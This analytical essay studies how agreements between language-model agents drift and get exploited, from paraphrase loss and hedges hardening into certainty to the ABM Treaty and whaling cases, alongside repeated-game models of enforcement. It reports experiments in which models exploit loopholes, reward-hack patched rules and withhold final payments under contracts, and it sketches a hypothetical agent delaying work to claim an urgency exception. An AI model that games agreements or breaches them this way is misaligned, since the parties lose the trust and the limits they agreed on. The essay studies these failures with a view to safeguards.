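Language-model agents copy text constantly. They summarise their notes when the context fills up, brief other agents on a job and tidy shared files. Suppose a qualifying clause survives each such handover with probability 0.95, independently of the other handovers. The chance that it survives 14 in a row is

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49.

An error rate of 5% per handover looks tolerable, but over 14 handovers it removes the clause about half the time. To keep a 90% chance that the clause survives all 14, each handover would have to preserve it with probability 0.9925. The loss accumulates because each agent copies the previous agent's copy. If all 14 agents copied the original directly, each would have a 95% chance of getting the clause.

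The 0.95 is only an illustration, and experiments on retelling suggest that no single rate fits all kinds of content. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) used six models to pass 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps, with five chains for each combination of model, text and task. Depending on the task, each agent had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

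They were looking for attractors, meaning values towards which texts move wherever they start. For each property, they fitted a straight line:

value after 50 steps = I + s × value at the start

Texts that start out different stay different if s is close to 1, but end up in nearly the same place if s is close to 0. The attractor is at I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − |s|. With made-up values of I = 8 and s = 0.2, the attractor for reading difficulty is at 10. A text that starts at 20 falls to 12 after one chain and to 10.4 after a second.

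Looser tasks produced stronger attraction, with "continue" the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. Results after a single step poorly predicted results after a long chain. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at first but more after nine steps. These models are old, and none of the four properties shows whether an exception or a condition survived.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) marked 26 items in a short invented news article about library renovations, including names, sums, dates, quotations and hedges. They then had a chain of 100 agents pass the article along, telling each agent to share "the important parts" with the next, and ran 100 such chains. On average, 8.8 of the 26 items survived.

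Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. A constant survival rate of 0.95 per step would leave 9.3 items after 20 steps, close to the actual count of about nine. But the same rate would leave only 0.15 items after 100 steps, and the actual count hardly fell after step 20. How long an item lasted depended on its type. The name of the town survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities had half-lives of more than 100 steps. Hedges had a half-life of one step, and quotations, percentages and durations had half-lives of one to three steps. Asking the model at the end to write for a human reader did not restore any of the lost items.

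If agreements behave the same way, "30 a minute" should last much longer than the words around it. A note that Cedar has waived the limit "for this week" might soon lose those last three words. The evidence for this is limited, though, because the experiment used one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and its article contained only two hedges and one duration. An agent that has to pick out the important parts is also free to drop the rest, and the texts shrank from 195 words to about 50.

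*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an earlier rumour-chain experiment in which language models had retold a message faithfully. The agents had been told to pass it on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message diverged from the original significantly faster.

### When "may have agreed" becomes "agreed"

A paraphrase can keep every claim in a text and still change how certain those claims sound. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from X-ray reports. One report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on the X-ray, but a model's paraphrase presented it as the explanation. Most of the models raised the expressed certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

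Repeated paraphrasing raised the certainty of more of the medical texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it in 20% of them after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. In the scientific texts, most of the change came with the first paraphrase, and later ones added little. Larger models did not reliably do better. When the researchers told the models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and increases became about as common as decreases.

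Another model judged these changes. Its judgments matched the average human opinion better than a typical person's did, but people agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara also found that text could become either more or less assertive. They passed along ten versions of one text, from very hedged to extremely assertive, and all ten ended near 4.4 on a ten-point scale. Hedged statements still became firmer in both studies.

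Summarizing a guess about a party's consent as actual consent may be more dangerous to an agreement than losing a clause. Suppose Birch's agent writes "Alder seems fine with counting port closures as urgent", and a later summary reads "Alder agreed that port closures count as urgent". The file now records consent that Alder never gave, and anyone who checks whether the parties accepted the broad reading will wrongly conclude that they did.

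### Earlier work on language drift

Before agents ran on ready-made language models, researchers saw training change the meaning of agents' messages. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained pairs of agents to negotiate in English over how to divide a set of objects. When the training updated both agents, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers kept one agent fixed. In 2019, Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela trained one agent to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German, with rewards that depended only on the German. The German improved as the agents came to understand each other better, but the English got worse, and an English speaker could no longer rely on it.

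In those experiments, training changed the agents. The models behind Alder, Birch and Cedar can stay the same while the text they read changes, so the older results do not apply directly. A closer case is *Searching for Structure* (2024), in which two language models gradually gave an artificial language more structure by communicating in it. But those models started from random words, and had no agreed meanings that could change.

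### Shared-understanding drift

The best-known kind of drift in current guidance for organisations involves facts as well as rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, calls it "shared-understanding drift". As agents in a shared environment keep adapting to one another, their common vocabulary, conventions and treatment of shared files gradually move away from the truth, or from the task that people gave them. This can happen without an initial error or a decision to change anything, even when each agent reasons correctly from the information it has.

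The framework describes two routes. An invented fact or file can enter the shared environment, where other agents treat it as real. Agents can also adjust to one another's interpretation of a task until it no longer matches what the person who set the task meant. The meaning of "urgent" could change by the second route, and the shared file could contribute to the change. Reid and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of any check against the original task. They recommend defining key terms in the agents' instructions and labelling the shared material that somebody has verified.

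One example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

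The case shows that a shared file can influence agents more than corrections do, but it doesn't fit the definition well, because it began with an obvious error and that error was factual. Agents can check whether a mailing list exists, but if they have changed the meaning of "urgent", they can only check it against what the parties originally agreed.

The framework treats this problem separately when it arises between organisations, since two firms may use the same word differently from the start. Even a fixed message format does not prevent this, because each side can mean something different by a field called "deadline". Reid and colleagues advise the parties to define such terms in the agreement and to say in advance whose reading will settle a dispute.

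The framework classifies ways for systems to fail and suggests remedies, but it does not report how often or how far agents' shared understanding drifts. For the claim that agents jointly shift the interpretation of a task, it cites *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026), which is itself a position paper. That paper defines "constraint drift" as a safety constraint losing practical force over a multi-agent run. Both documents describe the same danger, which is a reason to look for it, but they do not establish that it is common.

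### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In one well-documented human case, the United States changed its reading of a treaty without changing the text. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which it signed with the Soviet Union in 1972, limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. In 1983, President Reagan called for research into such defences. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, included work on lasers in space.

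Article V of the treaty forbids the parties to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air or in space, or mobile on land. Whether this covered lasers depended on two other passages. Article II defines an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D, which accompanies the treaty, provides that if systems "based on other physical principles" are created in future, the parties will discuss specific limits on them.

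In October 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, argued that Article II defined ABM systems by the technology of 1972, so Article V banned only sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based versions of that technology. If the treaty already covered future technology, he argued, the parties would not have needed Agreed Statement D, which dealt with systems based on other physical principles. He added that, according to the secret negotiating record, the Soviet side had never accepted a wider ban.

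Defenders of the traditional reading answered that "currently" marked the three components as examples, and that the treaty defined an ABM system by what it does. Agreed Statement D begins by referring to Article III, which allowed each side to deploy a small number of ABM systems at fixed sites on land. The defenders therefore read the statement as covering new technology at those sites and Article V as banning space-based systems of every kind, so that neither passage was redundant.

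Within days, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the broad reading was legally justified but that the programme would keep to the narrow one. The Soviet Union rejected the broad reading. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the ratification hearings, the later conduct of both governments and the negotiating record. He concluded in March 1987 that the executive had presented the narrow reading to the Senate, which had approved the treaty on that basis in 1972. Congress then restricted the missile-defence budget to tests that fitted the narrow reading. In 1988, the Senate approved another arms treaty on the condition that the United States would interpret it as the President and the Senate had both understood it at the time of consent.

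The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. The treaty granted a right to withdraw, so the United States used an open procedure to remove the limit after failing to do so by reinterpretation.

Unlike in the port closure, the negotiators in the ABM dispute had foreseen new technology. The parties' lawyers disagreed about how three passages fitted together, a kind of uncertainty that even careful drafting can create. The broad reading was also public from the start, so opponents could attack it before anyone acted on it. Opponents also had a record from 1972 of what the executive had said the words meant, whereas Alder, Birch and Cedar have no such record for "urgent".

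### When later practice counts

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets out when conduct after signing can affect what a treaty means. Interpreters must start in good faith from the ordinary meaning of the terms, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Along with the context, they must consider any later agreement between the parties about interpretation, and later practice in applying the treaty, but only if that practice "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation".

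One party's practice alone cannot meet that last condition, however long it lasts. In 2018, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, explained that the parties must share an understanding that they are aware of and accept. Silence can count as acceptance, but only when the circumstances call for a reaction. The states that drafted the Convention also dropped a proposed article that would have allowed practice to modify a treaty, so interpreting a text remains distinct from amending it, though the line between them is not always clear.

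The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, though it accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 31 of the Convention, later practice gave no support to the broad reading of the ABM Treaty, because the Soviet Union rejected that reading.

The same test gives sensible answers about the quota in simple cases. If only Birch's agent counts port closures as urgent, its practice is no evidence of what Alder and Cedar accept. If it tells the other two and they reply that they will do the same, the three have agreed on a reading. Neither answer depends on whether the reading was honest, since an honest reading is only Birch's view until the others accept it, and they can knowingly accept a self-serving one.

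The test works less well at step 6 of the "urgent" example. All three agents now follow the broad reading, each knows that the others do, and none objects, so their practice appears to establish agreement. But no agent compared the new reading with the old one, because none of them still had it. States can forget too, but they have archives, officials and other states to remind them. Agents that work from summaries may lose the earlier understanding within weeks. Such an agent's acceptance should count only if it saw both readings at the time, for example the original test cases next to the proposed note.

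Silence is also weaker evidence of acceptance among agents than among governments. An agent cannot be expected to react to an edit to a shared file if its software never loaded that file into its context. Requiring an explicit reply from each agent would solve this easily, since agents can answer in seconds and, unlike governments, have no diplomatic reasons to stay quiet.

But even three explicit replies may count for less than they seem to. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the three firms rent the same model, their agents may all accept a poor reading because they share a weakness, and the third acceptance then adds little to the first. The firms may also never have authorised their agents to interpret the agreement. Nunn similarly complained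 that the executive could not change by itself what the Senate had approved.

A storm exception interprets the rule, since it settles a case that the original words left open, but a reading that makes 20 of every 45 requests urgent amends it by changing how much each firm may send. If nearly every query has a same-day deadline, that reading removes the limit altogether. Agents that want that result should put a new limit to a vote, so that their firms can see what they are giving up.

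## How ambiguity is exploited

When Birch's agent repriced 600 shipments after the port closed, it interpreted "urgent work" the way it thought the other two firms would have wanted. An agent can also deliberately use the term to take more than its share. Suppose Alder's agent knows that all three firms used "urgent work" to mean goods waiting at a loading dock. It has 200 routine price queries due on Friday and holds them back until an hour before the deadline. By then they are urgent in any ordinary sense of the word, so it sends them at 60 a minute.

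### What makes a reading a loophole

A loophole is a reading of a rule that fits its words, defeats its evident purpose and favours the agent that adopts it. An agent exploits a loophole when it chooses that reading knowing that the parties meant another. Alder's delay exploited a loophole because the parties made the exception for emergencies, and Alder created this one so it could send at twice the agreed rate.

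With slightly different facts, Alder's agent could have sent the same 60 requests without exploiting a loophole. If Alder's firm calls anything due that day "urgent", and its agent did not know that the others used the word more narrowly, the agent misunderstood the agreement. If the queries could have waited a week, no reading of the clause would cover them, and Alder would be in open breach. If nobody had considered the case, as with the port closure, the agent had to use its discretion, and it did so fairly if it would have accepted the same decision from Cedar. Alder may gain from a fair decision too, so a gain alone does not prove that an agent exploited a loophole.

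The clause's purpose also has to be evident. If Alder wanted the clause to cover busy afternoons and Cedar wanted it to cover disasters, the firms never shared a purpose that an interpretation could defeat.

An agent that deliberately exploits a loophole must see that the words allow two readings, work out which one the other party meant, and choose the alternative because the intended reading conflicts with its own goal. An observer who sees only the result can't tell whether the agent did this. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases in which agents received instructions with ambiguous verbs, such as "finalize", which can mean saving something or sending it. None of the agents mentioned the ambiguity before acting. They had no apparent reason to prefer one meaning, so silence about an ambiguity is weak evidence of exploitation. Experimenters need to check separately how the agent understood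 the words.

### What models did with "some gold rings"

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) included such a check in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, which tested 14 models on three kinds of ambiguous request. In the first experiment, they instructed the model to keep as many objects of one kind as possible, but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Giving none would be a refusal, while giving exactly one would exploit a loophole, because someone who asks for "some gold rings" almost certainly wants more than one.

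When a user asked for "some" objects, Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly one in about two-thirds of trials (318 of 480). Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Qwen models generally gave more than one. When asked separately whether the user wanted one object or several, 11 of the 14 models, including all the large ones, answered correctly every time. Misunderstanding the request therefore doesn't explain why Llama and Gemini gave only one. They did so whether they had ten objects or 10,000 and regardless of price, whereas a person would probably give away more paper clips than sports cars.

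The second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C". In one card game, a player earned 10 points if the card was diamond-shaped and had a white background or had a letter H, and 90 points otherwise. The model held a black, heart-shaped card with an H. If the first two conditions are grouped, the H is enough and the card earns 10. If the last two are grouped, the card must also be a diamond, so it earns 90. The researchers also tested each rule with the point values swapped. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model that always grouped the conditions the same way would average 50, and one that always chose whichever grouping earned more points would score 100.

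Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched most, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but even Claude fell far short of 100. All three followed the rule at least 93% of the time when it allowed only one answer. A version about tax law gave similar results, but there the three models usually said the government would prefer the client to pay less. Some models argued that high rates can reduce revenue. They may not have seen a conflict between their goal and the government's.

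The card game has a different weakness. Choi and colleagues checked whether the models understood the rule's intent by asking what the opponent would prefer, but an opponent always prefers the player to get fewer points, regardless of what the rule's author meant. The experiment shows that models change their reading of a rule to suit a goal, but not that they knew which reading was correct. This makes the experiment with "some" better evidence of loophole use in the strict sense.

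The third experiment used 36 stories from a study of how people use loopholes. In one, somebody asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the worker can fill it, use the loophole by adding a single sheet, or refuse. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash again chose the loophole more often than most of the other models. People take into account whether the request comes from a boss, a colleague or a subordinate, but this had no consistent effect on the models.

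Some of the models' written reasoning describes the exploit. Llama called "some" ambiguous and chose the smallest number that would satisfy the request. Claude concluded that its card earned 10 points. It then reread the rule because its task was to get as many points as possible, found the second grouping and claimed 90. Choi and colleagues caution that such text may not show how a model reached its answer. Models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length mostly did not exploit loopholes, so longer reasoning did not reliably lead to more exploitation.

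In all three experiments, researchers gave a model a goal and a single request, and nobody could respond to what it did, so the results do not settle how agents treat agreements with one another. A party to an agreement has helped choose the wording, gets something in return, and may face retaliation, which could make it more careful. But developers train models to help their users, and that training may influence an agent much less when it deals with another firm's agent.

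### Newer models

The models in that study are old by late 2026. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) used newer ones and more complicated rules in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took 32 real sets of rules, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and built a simulation around each set. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for outputs that score well. The model could read the rules and the scoring system, but nobody told it to look for loopholes.

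Its strategies matched 61.25% of the missing amendments on average. In the airline simulation, for example, it advised travellers to book a cheap ticket with a connection at their real destination, skip the last flight, and take only hand luggage, since checked bags go on to the end of the route.

Training explains only part of the result. Sampling many answers from the untrained model found 53.75% of the amendments, and this simpler method did better than training on invented rules in fictional worlds. The real loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model's pretraining data may have described them.

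Written patches often failed to close loopholes, which is more worrying for anyone drafting an agreement. Each time the model found a loophole, the researchers added a patch to the rules. When they continued training for 100 rounds on five sets of rules, later strategies often complied with the wording of the patches but used the same underlying trick. Larger penalties mostly delayed the model's first discovery of a loophole. When asked to review its own strategies, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

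An authority or a company had imposed these rules. For agreements between agents, the closest experiment found plain breaches of contract rather than the use of loopholes. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out 11-week catering contracts. Each model's partner was a program that kept to the contract until the model broke it, then stopped dealing with the model. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it was the customer, typically because it withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived.

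The contracts stated prices, quantities and payments, so a customer that kept the money was in open breach. An agent has little use for a loophole when it can refuse to pay without losing anything, and a customer at the end of a contract has no future deliveries to lose. The models' prompts also told them to maximise their own payoff. Forbidding unprovoked breaches, or telling the models that they would deal with their partners repeatedly, reduced the rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Loopholes should matter most in repeated dealings, where an open breach can lose an agent future trade. A direct test would need both an ambiguous term and a partner that can respond.

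### When a breach looks like urgent work

The repeated game between Alder and Birch shows how much protection an ambiguous term can give. When Birch recognised every excess and retaliated permanently, keeping to the limit was worthwhile if w, the weight on the next round, was at least 0.5. Now suppose that in each round Birch recognises an excess as a breach with probability q, and otherwise takes it for urgent work and keeps to the limit.

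As before, each agent gets 3 if both stay within the limit and 1 if both exceed it, while an agent that exceeds it alone gets 5. Birch judges each round separately, never mistakes compliance for a breach, and retaliates for ever once it recognises a breach.

Let V be the value to Alder of exceeding the limit in every round. Alder gets 5 now. From the next round on, it either faces retaliation, which is worth 1/(1 − w), or is back where it started, which is worth V:

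V = 5 + w[q/(1 − w) + (1 − q)V].

Solving for V gives

V = [5 + wq/(1 − w)] / [1 − w(1 − q)].

Keeping to the limit is worth 3/(1 − w). That is at least V when

3(1 − w + wq) ≥ 5(1 − w) + wq,

which simplifies to

q ≥ (1 − w)/w.

The formula is this simple because Alder's gain from one round of excess (5 − 3) equals its loss from each round of retaliation (3 − 1). At w = 0.5, q has to be 1, which matches the earlier result. At w = 0.8, q only has to be 0.25. Keeping to the limit is then worth 15 to Alder, while constant excess is worth 9 if Birch recognises every breach and about 16.1 if it recognises one in five.

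If the agreement had no exception for urgent work, Birch would only have to count requests, and q would be close to 1. With the exception, Birch has to look at what the requests were for and decide that they were not urgent. If it checks half of Alder's claims and rejects 40% of the false ones it checks, q is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and at w = 0.8 the agreement no longer holds. Birch could fix this by checking two-thirds of the claims, which would raise q to about 0.27.

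The value of q also depends on who has to be convinced. Suppose Birch and Cedar each independently recognise a false claim with probability 0.4. If either can start the retaliation alone, q is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If both have to agree that there was a breach, q is 0.4² = 0.16.

Allowing either agent to act alone has a drawback, because two judges also make more false accusations. Let f be the chance that an honest round sets off retaliation. The same algebra then gives

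q ≥ (1 − w)/w + 2f.

With w at 0.8 and f at 0.05, the required q rises from 0.25 to 0.35, because an agent that may face retaliation even when it complies has less to lose by breaching. Vague terms are likely to worsen both sides of this inequality, since they make a breach easier to excuse and an honest emergency easier to mistake for a breach.

Milder retaliation would require a higher q. In practice, q also depends on how often an agent uses the excuse. An agent that claims an emergency every minute will soon attract attention, so a careful exploiter would save the claim for when it has the most to gain.

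### Why parties leave terms vague

The three firms could have defined "urgent", but they could not have defined everything. A complete contingent contract is economists' term for an enforceable agreement that covers every possible situation, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews why people routinely fail to write one. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

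Nobody can foresee every case, and writing a term for a foreseeable one may cost more than it is worth. If a port closure has a 1% chance, and an unclear clause would then cost the firms 50 in lost work, a definition is worth at most 0.5 to them. Other terms are useless because nobody can verify the facts they depend on. For example, Birch cannot check how badly Alder's customer needs a price today.

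Parties also leave gaps on purpose. They may expect to renegotiate once they know more, or to let an adjudicator decide with better information. A party may also leave a gap to hide something. If Cedar expects a strike at its main port, asking for a strike exception would reveal how much it will soon need the database. A vague word can make agreement possible. If Alder insists that same-day deadlines count as urgent and Cedar insists that they don't, they may never sign anything, and each then gets 1 a round instead of 3. If they leave "urgent" undefined, both can sign and hope that the question rarely comes up.

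AI agents can leave contracts incomplete even though drafting text takes them very little effort. The models that Sajja and colleagues tested also negotiated contracts with one another, in conditions that included spoiled ingredients and lost deliveries. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, and none of the contracts had a contingency clause. The models added such clauses when prompted, but the clauses did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to keep.

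Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI system's reward to an incomplete contract. They argue that people manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply terms that the text leaves out. Someone paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because there is an implied term against breaking things. A robot whose reward depends only on the boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a way to consult such outside norms. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same framework to language models.

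Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human customs, and the models that gave away one ring could identify what the user wanted. A person carrying boxes who breaks the vase also expects to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed, and it is less clear what the equivalent consequences are for an agent. Even an agent that interprets an agreement perfectly may still need a partner that can recognise a breach and respond to it.

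### Precise rules and broad standards

A precise definition raises q. If "urgent" means that the goods are at a loading dock and the deadline is less than two hours away, Birch has little left to judge. Lawyers contrast rules like this with standards, such as "reasonable use", which leave most of the decision to whoever applies them. In 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is the better choice when the same kind of case keeps coming up. This favours a rule for agents that send requests every minute, and a clear number also helps to slow drift.

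The main objection to rules is that they go wrong in cases nobody foresaw when writing them. The dock definition would have excluded the port closure, even though all three firms might well have wanted an exception for it. An exploiter can also see from a precise rule exactly what it allows. The quota limits requests, so if the database accepts bundles, Alder could put 100 price queries into each request and stay under 30 requests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a related result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, that strong rewards for what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what is not, as when teachers paid by test scores teach to the test. The firms could ban bundling, but the patched regulations in Liu and colleagues' simulations suggest that an agent under pressure might find another way around the quota.

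The rule "Use the database reasonably" would cover both bundles and port closures. But each agent first judges its own use, and the others may judge it differently. If nobody has the authority to settle these disagreements, q falls and false accusations become more likely.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compared precise and loosely worded contracts in a board game. Two agents had to cross coloured squares, and each needed chips that the other held. On boards where neither could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a contract that software carried out square by square, and 46% with an ordinary-language contract that a judge model interpreted at each move.

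Disputes over meaning did not cause this gap, so it is weaker support for precise rules than it looks. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal, so the agents still had to trade. Agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed less than half as many further trades as the others, apparently because they thought the contract already covered what they needed. The game also had few surprises, which are the main reason to want a standard rather than a precise rule. Wyse and colleagues suggest that precise contracts may do worse when the parties can't foresee every outcome.

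### Whaling for research

The 1946 whaling convention left each government largely free to judge its own use of an exception that benefited it. Article VIII allows a member government to let its nationals kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it "thinks fit", and exempts this whaling from the rest of the treaty. It also permits the sale of the meat.

In 1982, the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, but withdrew its objection in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. The programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. A second programme, JARPA II, began in 2005 with planned annual catches of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Critics considered the research a cover for commercial whaling, and Australia took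 Japan to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 2010.

The judges had to decide what "for purposes of" research meant without simply accepting Japan's word. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014*, they asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated research aims. They rejected Australia's four criteria for genuine science, offered no definition of their own, and declined to base the decision on officials' motives. Japan could sell the meat, but it could not fund the research by killing more whales than the research justified. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether nonlethal methods could replace some of the killing, although the target for minke whales had roughly doubled.

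The Court held by twelve votes to four that Japan's whaling permits fell outside Article VIII (ICJ press release, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, 2014). It accepted, in a passage quoted in ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*, that the programme involved activities that could broadly be called scientific research. The Court could therefore reject Japan's use of the clause without finding that the research was a sham.

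Agents could apply the same test to "urgent work". Suppose Birch says it needs prices for 600 shipments and sends 40 urgent requests a minute on top of its ordinary ones. At one request per shipment, the job takes 15 minutes. If Birch is still sending at that rate after two hours, it has sent 4,800 urgent requests, eight times what its stated purpose requires. The other agents can see this without knowing Birch's motives, as long as Birch had to state its purpose at the start. The test is weaker against an agent that invents a purpose large enough to account for its requests. It can also be slow. The judgment on JARPA II came more than eight years after the programme began.

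The Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2014) said that the country would abide by the ruling. But the ruling had not banned lethal research as such, and the Fisheries Agency of Japan stressed this when it presented a new Antarctic programme. An expert panel concluded that the proposal did not show a need to kill whales, according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015). Japan went ahead with an annual quota of 333 minke whales, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Japan to exit whaling agreement* (2018).

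In October 2015, the Government of Japan (2015) also excluded disputes over living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. Other states could still use the procedures of the UN's law of the sea convention, but Australia could not bring another such case to the ICJ. In the repeated game, a party that can refuse a court's jurisdiction has some control over q.

In December 2018, Japan announced that it would leave the whaling convention. From July 2019, it would hunt whales commercially in its own waters and stop hunting in the Antarctic. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) complained that the Commission had never properly considered changing the moratorium, although it had a legal duty to do so by 1990. A party that sees no chance of amending a rule has more reason to stretch an exception to it.

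## How small departures add up

Birch and Cedar would notice if Alder went from 30 requests a minute to 60 overnight. If it went from 30 to 31, they would probably let it pass, since one extra request does no visible harm and arguing about it would take more effort than it saved. But they may then judge the next increase against 31 rather than 30.

### A model of creeping tolerance

The following model is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience and not taken from data. Each agent looks at how many ordinary requests an agent sent per minute in the last period and treats anything up to 3% above that as normal. All three have a backlog, so they use the whole allowance every time. After n periods, each agent sends

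30 × 1.03ⁿ

requests a minute. That is 39.1 after nine periods and 40.3 after ten, at which point the three agents together pass the 120 that the database can handle. After 24 periods each sends about 61, more than double the agreed limit. No step exceeds 3%, so a monitor that flags any rise of 5% since the last period would never raise an alarm.

Now suppose the agents also consult the written limit and give it a weight a in each judgement:

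next use = 1.03 × (a × 30 + (1 − a) × current use)

With a = 0, this is the first model again. With a = 0.2, use reaches 34.4 after ten periods and levels off at about 35.1. At that level, next period's use equals current use, so x = 6.18 + 0.824x, which gives x = 6.18/0.176.

| Weight on the written limit | Level at which each agent settles | Three agents together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, use keeps growing | No limit |
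| 0.05 | 71.9 | 216 |
| 0.1 | 42.3 | 127 |
| 0.2 | 35.1 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 31.9 | 96 |
| 1 | 30.9 | 93 |

The agents in every row are equally lenient about a single step and differ only in what they compare it with. If they compare it only with recent practice, the 3% increases compound. If they also consider the text, each judgement closes part of the gap between current use and 30, and at 35.1 this correction exactly offsets the 3% increase. Any weight on the text above about 0.03 eventually stops the growth, but the weight must be at least about 0.12 to keep the total within 120.

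For a language-model agent, the weight given to the agreement depends partly on what its software puts in its context. If the agent's notes contain last week's request counts but not the agreement, the weight is zero, however careful the agent is. Even with the limit in its context, an agent can still go by what the other agents are doing.

Use would not climb steadily if the agents had no backlog, or if they were as likely to send 3% less as 3% more. The model also leaves out the slowdown, which would give the agents a reason to check the total after ten periods, although by then they may regard 40 as the normal rate and blame something else. Nor does the model specify the length of a period. Staff at three companies might review their practice once a quarter, while agents that check recent traffic every hour would complete ten periods in ten hours.

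### Losing the agents that retaliate

A group can also lose its ability to respond to violations while its behavior stays the same. Suppose agents in a large population pair up to play 10-round matches of the basic game from the quota example. Retaliators follow the harsh policy from that example, in which one excess ends cooperation for good. Unconditional cooperators always keep to the limit, and constant defectors always exceed it. The table shows what the agent on the left earns in one match.

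| | Against a retaliator | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retaliator** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Constant defector** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

When there are no defectors, retaliators and unconditional cooperators behave identically, and both earn 30 in every match. Nobody can use a request log to tell the two kinds apart, and an operator who copies successful agents has no reason to prefer either.

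Let r be the share of retaliators, and let a single defector arrive. Against a retaliator it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, which makes 14. Against an unconditional cooperator it gets 5 ten times. On average it earns

14r + 50(1 − r) = 50 − 36r.

The others still earn about 30, because they rarely meet the defector. The defector earns 50 − 36r, where r is the share of retaliators, so it does better than the others when r is below 20/36, or about 56%. Populations with 50% and 60% retaliators look the same while everyone cooperates, but a defector would earn more than the others only in the first.

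Chance alone can carry a group across that line. Suppose 18 of 20 agents retaliate, and an operator occasionally replaces one agent with a copy of another, both picked at random. The number of retaliators is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, so the chance that it falls to 11 (55%) before it reaches 20 is (20 − 18)/(20 − 11), or about 22%. Biologists call this random change neutral drift. The problem would be worse if retaliators lost 0.1 a round by watching their partners. They would then earn 29 a match, and an operator who copied the best earners would steadily remove them.

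A group can still recover after its share of retaliators falls below 56%. Once defectors appear, a retaliator earns 9 against each of them and an unconditional cooperator earns nothing, so retaliators start to gain on unconditional cooperators. If the share was only slightly too low, this gain can be enough to stop the defectors. But a lone retaliator among defectors earns 9 a match, while the defectors earn 10 from one another, so a group that has lost nearly all its retaliators does not regain them this way.

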